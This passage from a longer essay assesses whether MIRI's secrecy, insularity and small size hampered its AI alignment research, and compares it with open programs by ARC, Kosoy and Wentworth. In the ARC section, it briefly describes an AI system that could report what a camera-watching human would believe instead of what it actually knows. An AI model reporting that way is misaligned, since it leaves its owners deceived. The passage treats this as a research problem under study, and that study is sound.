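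Some testimony also suggests that openness had brought MIRI little. One supporter of the 2018 policy recalled that the staff had written a stack of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly sprang up around them, but hardly anyone read the papers or built on them. The supporter had been unable to follow the research for years, until Garrabrant and Demski explained it more clearly. If outsiders were ignoring the papers, MIRI lost little feedback when it stopped writing them. But it also gave up the chance to attract readers with a better explanation, as *Embedded Agency* had just done.

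### Insularity and the effect of MIRI's pessimism

Taylor blames insularity as well as secrecy. She describes "rarity narratives", stories in which the future depends on a few special people. She says MIRI's staff thought they could outpace the rest of the world partly because they were "actually trying" and others weren't. She thinks such stories can lead a group to stop learning from other sources and push its members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their ability.

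Taylor does not object to a group having ambitious aims. She points out that the small circle behind quantum mechanics had an enormous effect, and she considers her own work rare and important. Her test is to compare a thinker's public output with what one can learn elsewhere, and to follow the citations to see where the ideas came from. Outsiders can apply this test to the FairBot paper or logical induction, but not to the program MIRI kept private.

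Kosoy has criticized MIRI in similar terms. She credits it with pioneering the field and making important progress, but says it missed an opportunity to do much more. The faults she lists include an echo chamber, too much deference to the founders' views, poor organization, and too little engagement with earlier research, which she blames on hubris. She mostly kept these opinions to herself while MIRI was paying her, although she says it never pressured her to keep quiet.

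The published papers only partly support the charge that the team overlooked earlier research. The papers on logical induction and Cartesian frames credit older work. The charge fits the decision theory work better, since Schwarz's referee report pointed to related theories by academic philosophers. However, reviewed papers probably show a team at its most outward-looking, and outsiders had no chance to notice if the private program overlooked relevant research.

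Kosoy also thinks the way MIRI gave up did damage. Because MIRI had invented and promoted agent foundations, many people took its near-declaration of defeat to mean that any similar approach was doomed. Its extreme pessimism also discouraged people from taking its views seriously, because if those views were true, people seemed doomed anyway and might as well assume they were false. She considers that pessimism overconfident because people understand AI and agency too poorly to be sure of anything, including when advanced AI will arrive.

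If she is right about the reaction, people drew too strong a conclusion. One team's failure at a very hard problem is weak evidence about the whole approach, just as it is weak evidence about secrecy. Researchers who suspected secrecy was to blame had even less reason to give up, because they could try the approach openly. But most of them could not see what MIRI had tried, so they had to rely on its leaders' judgment that it was not working.

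Kosoy proposes a separate community for mathematical theory and experiments to test it, with its own organizations, conferences, academic laboratories and perhaps journals. She wants it to engage with the rest of AI safety without being diluted. It would keep some of the independence that Soares valued, but its members would publish, and there would be many more than twenty of them.

### Wei Dai and Richard Ngo on MIRI's strategy

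A different objection is that MIRI asked too much of a small team. In 2026 Ngo published a retrospective that blamed much of the alignment field's trouble on Open Philanthropy and on researchers who worked closely with AI companies. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people, including MIRI's leaders, are at strategy and philosophy. Dai said those leaders had planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI themselves, with a small team that might include only one philosopher. More money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for that attempt.

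Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's stated plans from around 2013 and the lack of any clear retraction until much later. He also cited Taylor, who told him sometime after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push to build human-level AI. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving toward a more limited system that would carry out one decisive task. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating the case. Dai relied partly on Taylor, so their accounts are not fully independent.

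If Dai is right, the team's small size was a much more serious weakness than it would be for a group working only on theory. Two or three people can find a concept that everyone else then uses, as Turing did, but a small team that also means to build the first such machine has to outpace companies with thousands of engineers. In his public case in 2018, Soares set the team a less demanding goal, because he expected other people to build AI and wanted to help them understand the problem more clearly.

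Ngo's main defense was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand agency, not to spend a lot of money and computing power on systems nobody understood. If that step failed, it would do little harm, and if it succeeded, everyone could better decide what to do next. Another reader agreed that MIRI's attempt had not left the world significantly worse off, and doubted that there had been any other competent, sustained attempt to solve the technical problem.

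In *What just happened?* (2026), the next post in his series, Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, helping the three leading companies "under the banner of safety". This supports the worry behind MIRI's policy, that people who set out to make AI safe can end up making it more powerful. But Ngo mostly describes practical work on the companies' own systems, and the agent-foundations papers that MIRI did publish do not seem to have advanced capabilities. Secrecy may have prevented some harm from the 2017 program, but not much if the program produced very little.

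### The published and private work at MIRI

MIRI ran a more open line of research and a private one at the same time, under the same leaders and with many of the same beliefs about AI, so comparing them seems a good test of the effect of secrecy. The more open line produced Cartesian frames, factored sets and infra-Bayesianism between 2020 and 2021, while the private one stalled.

MIRI's description of its new work and its agent-foundations research makes them look fairly comparable. Its 2018 update called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and gave both the same goal of clearing up confusion about ideas such as alignment. Still, there are several reasons not to credit openness with the difference in results.

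One difference between the programs was their task. A mathematician can succeed by proving a theorem about an idealized agent, even if nobody ever builds that agent. Researchers in the private program were looking for a replacement for gradient descent and had to write software that worked. Researchers can make many small advances toward such a goal and still fail, whereas those in agent foundations could publish each advance as a result.

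The groups also differed in staff, with the agent-foundations team made up mostly of mathematicians and the private program relying much more on engineers. If the two groups had swapped policies, the mathematicians might still have produced more theorems.

MIRI also withheld some of the agent-foundations team's work, so the two teams differed less in openness than it appears. Outsiders are comparing the best work of a partly open team with nothing from a closed one. The private program's public record might look the same even if it had found something as good as logical induction.

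Comparing the agent-foundations team with its own past avoids some of these problems, since the questions stayed similar. FairBot and logical induction came before 2018, and the later results have so far had less influence, though they have also had less time to attract users. Taylor wrote in 2021 that MIRI had published far fewer good papers since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She also said that she had become disillusioned and could not easily separate that from a real decline. Other things also changed in those years. Taylor and Critch left, the private program took much of the leaders' attention, and the team may already have solved the easier problems.

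The histories of individual results are more informative than the totals. The FairBot paper depended on an outsider's proof, while Soares's tiling result, from the private program, was apparently never published. The tiling result fits the view that closed teams leave ideas unfinished, but it is only one example, and open researchers abandon papers too.

### Small theory groups that published as they went

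Other small groups have worked on the theory of alignment without MIRI's secrecy policy. If secrecy was the main obstacle, they should have got much further than MIRI.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. That December, it published a report on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond that its owners can see only through a camera. A thief might put a picture in front of the lens, and the owners want the system to tell them if it has detected this. They can train it on cases where they know the answer, but in those cases a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. The answers differ only when the camera image is misleading and nobody has noticed, which is when the owners need the truth.

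ARC invited the public to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in prizes, but none fully solved the problem. It then looked for a way to explain a neural network's behavior that is less demanding than a proof but more reliable than a guess. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues described what such a method should do and said that they did not yet have one. By 2025 ARC was concentrating on a narrower test of whether someone can estimate a network's average output with less computation by examining its parameters than by running it on random examples. Early in 2026 it published a set of tiny networks as a challenge, because it could not yet fully explain some of them. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with many billions in the systems that companies sell.

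Kosoy's program uses learning theory, the mathematics of how well an agent can perform while learning about its surroundings. A typical result is a *regret bound*, an upper limit on the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best strategy from the start. She published a research agenda in 2018 and a long update in 2023 that listed many open problems. In 2024 and 2025 she and Appel proved regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents. These are solid mathematical results, but they do not provide a way to align a real system. Her program is not a fully independent comparison, because MIRI supported some of her work.

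John Wentworth, who had recommended studying discoveries made only once, works on whether different minds will divide the world into the same concepts. If they do, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system. With David Lorell, he has studied variables they call *natural latents*. Suppose someone flips a biased coin two thousand times and splits the flips into two batches of a thousand. Either batch is enough to estimate the coin's bias closely, and once the bias is known, seeing one batch doesn't help predict the other. A natural latent is a variable with both properties. If two agents make the same predictions about the flips and each has a natural latent in its model, the two latents must be equivalent, because each contains all the information the batches share and nothing else.

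Real data fit these conditions only approximately, so the theory needs proofs that small errors stay small. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted one such proof. Within about two months, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that it was wrong, and Lorell soon published a version that used a different measure of error. This is the clearest example in any of these programs of what a closed team gives up. Wentworth and Lorell are capable and had checked the proof, but Gillen and Harwood caught the mistake because they could read it. A colleague inside MIRI might have caught a mistake like this too, but fewer people could have looked for it.

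Wentworth's program has a larger gap that outside readers have not closed. One critic on LessWrong granted that the mathematics might be correct but thought it very unlikely that an advanced AI system would rely on such concepts enough for people to use them to steer it. The critic pointed out that temperature and entropy look like perfectly natural concepts, yet nobody had correctly formalized either by 1600, after our species had existed for some 200,000 years. A supporter replied that some theory of this kind is unavoidable, because anyone who wants to tell whether a system is deceptive first has to know what deception would look like inside it.

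The same critic argued that all theoretical alignment research lacks reliable feedback. Physicists can test an elegant theory by experiment, but a theory of idealized agents can remain appealing for years without anyone learning whether it applies to real ones. If the critic is right, publishing lets outsiders catch errors in the proofs, as Gillen and Harwood did, but helps much less in showing whether the researchers are proving the right things.

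None of the three open programs has produced a reliable method for aligning a powerful system, so secrecy cannot be the whole reason that MIRI fell short of its larger goal. The difficulty of the problem, given the time available, explains all four records fairly well. Unlike MIRI's 2017 program, though, the open programs have left definitions, theorems and corrected mistakes that a newcomer can start from. Some of that difference exists by definition, since outsiders can't see a closed team's results, good or bad.

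The comparison is better evidence about closure than about size or insularity. All three programs were about as small as MIRI or smaller. They also drew many of their readers and critics from the same few forums, so if MIRI was insular, they may have been too. Nobody has put several hundred researchers from many backgrounds to work on these questions, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether twenty people were too few.
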